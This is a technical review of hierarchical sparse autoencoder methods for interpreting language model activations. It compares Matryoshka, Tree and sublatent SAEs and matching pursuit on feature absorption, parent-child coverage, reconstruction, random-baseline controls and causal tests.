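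Absorption subtracts child content from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the inner levels less:

β₁‖a − â₁‖² + β₂‖a − â₂‖² + … + βₙ‖a − âₙ‖²

In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward. A constant of about 0.75 kept absorption low and did better than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on several tests, including probing with few latents. Heavier inner levels did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance both faults for every parent, because some parents have children that occur more often than others.

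So a parent latent's direction depends partly on a weight the researcher chose. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also notes that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and can vary between training runs.

### A small dictionary for each parent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't link a child latent to a particular parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) add these links in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Two of them also worked on the geometric theory of hierarchical concepts, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what is specific to corgis. The team built its dictionary around this sum.

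A top-level SAE first chooses the 32 strongest of its latents. Each of these has a small SAE of its own, which sees the activation only through a space of 4 or 8 dimensions and keeps one sublatent. The reconstruction adds up both parts for every active top-level latent j:

â = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼsⱼ)

Here zⱼ and dⱼ are the strength and direction of the top-level latent, sⱼ is the output of its small SAE, and Uⱼ maps that output back to the full space. The loss adds 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, so that its latents must describe the activation as well as select small SAEs. Two further penalties discourage redundant latents and unnecessary activity, but neither seemed to be needed for a hierarchy to appear.

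The researchers trained this dictionary on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia in many languages. One top-level latent responded to marriage, with sublatents for divorce and engagement. Another responded to airports, with a sublatent for American ones. The top level also seemed less tied to particular languages. The researchers compared the eight strongest latents for a sentence in English with the eight strongest for the same sentence in French. On average, 8.4 of the 16 appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE.

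Muchane and colleagues report that their hierarchical SAE shows less absorption than an ordinary SAE, and that absorption increases more slowly as the dictionary grows. The architecture does not rule out absorption, however. A sublatent can't turn off its own parent, but if "starts with S" and "short" are both top-level latents, one could still absorb the other.

They also report much better reconstruction. But each of the 32 active top-level latents can add a sublatent, so up to 64 latents contribute, compared with 32 in the ordinary SAE. A fair test would give the ordinary SAE the same number of active latents, or count the bits needed to specify which latents are active. The hierarchy might still have an advantage under the second measure, because choosing one of 16 sublatents takes fewer bits than choosing one of thousands of latents.

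### Extracting directions in sequence

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder calculates all the strengths at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat the search on what remains, up to a fixed number of steps.

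After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed. This resembles the theory of hierarchical concepts, in which a child difference is perpendicular to its parent. The method guarantees this only for the latest direction, but the researchers found that the remainder was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too. On synthetic trees with some similarity between siblings, the method recovered structure that other dictionaries missed.

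A right angle during encoding doesn't prevent absorption, though. Suppose the activation is the sum of a parent direction p and a child direction c, and the dictionary contains p, c and an absorbed latent pointing along p + c. Scaled to length 1, these three directions have dot products of 1, 1 and 1.41 with the activation. The first step selects the absorbed latent, which reconstructs the whole activation, so the parent is never selected.

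This may be why the method did badly on real activations, even though its results on synthetic trees had not suggested it would. In GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary SAE that limits the number of active latents. The matching pursuit latents were also less interpretable, although the method had the best reconstruction of the four designs tested.

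### When the parent fires with the child

Both a Matryoshka SAE and one with matching pursuit produce a plain list of latents, so someone has to find the parents and children afterwards. The usual method calculates how often the candidate parent fires when the child does:

coverage = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which the child fires)

If coverage is above a chosen threshold, the pair counts as parent and child. *Tree SAE* argues that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a real hierarchy.

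One problem is that a latent that fires very often can be mistaken for a parent. In one dictionary, latent 3098 fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning. Its direction was close to the one along which activations vary most. Many latents with clear meanings had perfect coverage with it, so the usual method would list them all as its children.

Weak activations cause a different problem, as with the apparent child mentioned at the start of the report. Latent 1343 responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Three other latents fired only when it did. Two covered narrower cases of the same concept, one of them Monday. The third, the apparent child, was latent 15275, which responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 was also very weakly active on these political words, and the coverage formula counts any activity above zero.

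*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition, which requires both decoder directions to help rebuild the child's concept. The researchers train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and use its direction d* as an estimate of the concept. With all directions at length 1, the score is

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

The score is the lower of the two similarities, so a good child can't make up for an unrelated parent. Latent 1343 scored well with its two temporal children and much worse with the political one. The new condition isn't sufficient either. For the Monday latent, a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe slightly better than latent 1343 did, so coverage is still needed to exclude the prefix latent.

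The score also has a weakness, because it depends on what the probe has to distinguish. In the two-feature example, the probe that separates child inputs from all others by the widest margin points along c. This probe has zero similarity with p, so the score would rule out the true parent. In real data, other examples of the parent may be a small part of what the probe must exclude, which would leave some of the parent's direction in d*. But the score could still vary with how many siblings the training examples contain.

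### Building the tree during training

The Tree SAE arranges latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can fire only if its parent does. The loss has the same form as in a Matryoshka SAE, with each layer added to the ones before it. *Tree SAE* gives a mathematical argument, for a simplified case with one parent and one child, that this loss pulls the parent's direction towards the child's concept.

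The tree changes during training. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error. A parent that fires often or leaves a lot unexplained therefore receives more children. The rule doesn't use meaning, so any sensible groups have to form as the children train in their new positions.

The researchers compared dictionaries with about 24,000 latents at layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, and both had less than an ordinary SAE. Tree SAEs were about as interpretable as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better than both other designs. They also had many more parent–child pairs that satisfied the new condition. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of each other. But some of the Tree SAEs' pairs still failed the condition,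 and they had more latents that never fired than the other designs did.

There are more valid pairs partly because the architecture guarantees perfect coverage and the loss favours high reconstruction scores. Another result in the same paper is more informative about the activations because it comes from ordinary SAEs, whose design favours neither condition. In those SAEs, pairs with higher coverage also tended to satisfy the reconstruction condition more often.

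### What a recovered parent is evidence for

A nested loss produces a parent from only some sets of children. Suppose an inner level has room for one latent, and four equally common children, each of length 1, never occur together. If their vectors are perpendicular, a latent for their average leaves an error of 0.75, the same as a latent for only one child. The latent for the average fires four times as often, so with any sparsity penalty, the latent for a single child has the lower total loss.

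If any two children have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average leaves an error of 0.375, while a latent that fires on one child leaves 0.75. The parent latent therefore gives the lower loss unless the penalty per active latent is above 0.5. In this simple case, the parent latent appears because the children overlap, which is some evidence against the view that it is only a summary.

However, the loss responds only to the overlap, so any of these designs might learn a clean "animal" latent even for the imaginary model with no animal detector. Bussmann and colleagues write that absorption on "Lily" obscures the fact that the model treats Lily as a female name. Their dictionary shows that "Lily" shares a direction with other female words, but it doesn't show that later layers treat it as one of them.

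### Controls

Researchers can most easily judge how much of a hierarchy comes from the method when there is no hierarchy to find. They could train the same design on synthetic data without nesting, on shuffled activations, or on a language model with random weights, and count the parents and children it reports. A Tree SAE would show perfect coverage in all these cases because its architecture enforces it. Other evidence of a hierarchy would count only to the extent that it exceeded the control result.

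The main experiments on Matryoshka SAEs, Tree SAEs and Muchane and colleagues' architecture don't include such controls. They compare different dictionaries on the same trained model, so they show which design finds more hierarchy but not how much it would find in data that has none. Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic test used only nested features, so it doesn't show this either.

Other studies come closer, but they use ordinary SAEs. Plascencia included data with no nested pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' *HiPACE* compared real word families with randomly assembled ones. Peng and colleagues ran simulations on both flat and hierarchical data. In the hierarchical case, they removed the parent's direction before comparing a learned child with the true one. This treats c and p + c as the same child, so they separately tested whether latents fire on the right inputs. Someone could apply both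 tests to a Matryoshka or Tree SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating SAEs on large synthetic data sets, would be well suited to this.

Comparisons with random baselines have cast doubt on some common measures of SAE quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. When the researchers fed the rebuilt activations back into the language model, the frozen versions did only modestly worse. A version that allowed small changes to the decoder directions sometimes did better than a fully trained SAE. With five latents per task, the frozen versions also came within 3% to 8% of trained SAEs at classifying inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the same problem for scores that measure how easily a language model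 can describe a latent. Such scores can't show that a parent latent matches something the model learned.

### Reconstruction and causal tests

Better reconstruction with the same number of active latents would be stronger evidence than a low absorption score, because it would show that the hierarchy describes the activations more efficiently. A Matryoshka SAE doesn't reconstruct better than an ordinary SAE, and wouldn't be expected to, because its inner levels add constraints. The result for Muchane and colleagues' architecture is unclear because that architecture can use twice as many latents.

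Tree SAEs provide the best evidence of this kind, since they reconstructed better than an ordinary SAE with the same limit on active latents. But the tree wasn't the only difference. The researchers applied an extra loss, meant to revive unused latents, only to the first layer, which they say improved reconstruction but left more latents unused. Training the same architecture with each child latent fixed to a randomly assigned parent would help show whether the particular tree matters.

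Causal tests would be more relevant to how the model works. Bussmann and colleagues found that removing a Matryoshka SAE's latents for one concept damaged a classifier for that concept but had little effect on most classifiers for other concepts. The damage was more selective than with ordinary SAEs. But the classifiers are separate from the language model, so the test shows that the dictionary keeps the concepts apart without showing whether the model does.

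They also observed that, when more latents were active, the language model predicted text about as well from a Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions as from an ordinary SAE's, even though the Matryoshka SAE had a larger reconstruction error. They suggest that the Matryoshka latents may be closer to the model's own representations. This is reasonable, because prediction quality depends on how later layers use the activation. But the predictions were only comparable, and the frozen SAEs show that good predictions don't require latents that match the model's features.

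*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses the model's predictions to choose latents. After each training run, the researchers estimated how much each latent in the smallest level affected the next-token loss. They kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total effect, froze its encoder directions and retrained everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. These latents were evidently useful to the model's predictions, but they were not found independently in each run, because each run started with the encoder directions kept from the previous one. Measuring a latent's effect on the next-token loss also doesn't separate the parent concept's contribution from that of any child content mixed into the latent.

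A stricter test would use parent latents from one of these dictionaries in the experiment proposed earlier, which swaps "Europe" for "Asia" in many cities. If the parents reflect separate storage, the swap should change the continent without changing the country, and should do so more often than with an ordinary SAE that has the same number of active latents. If the edits fail, hedging might be one reason, because the latent for "in Europe" might also contain some of "in France".
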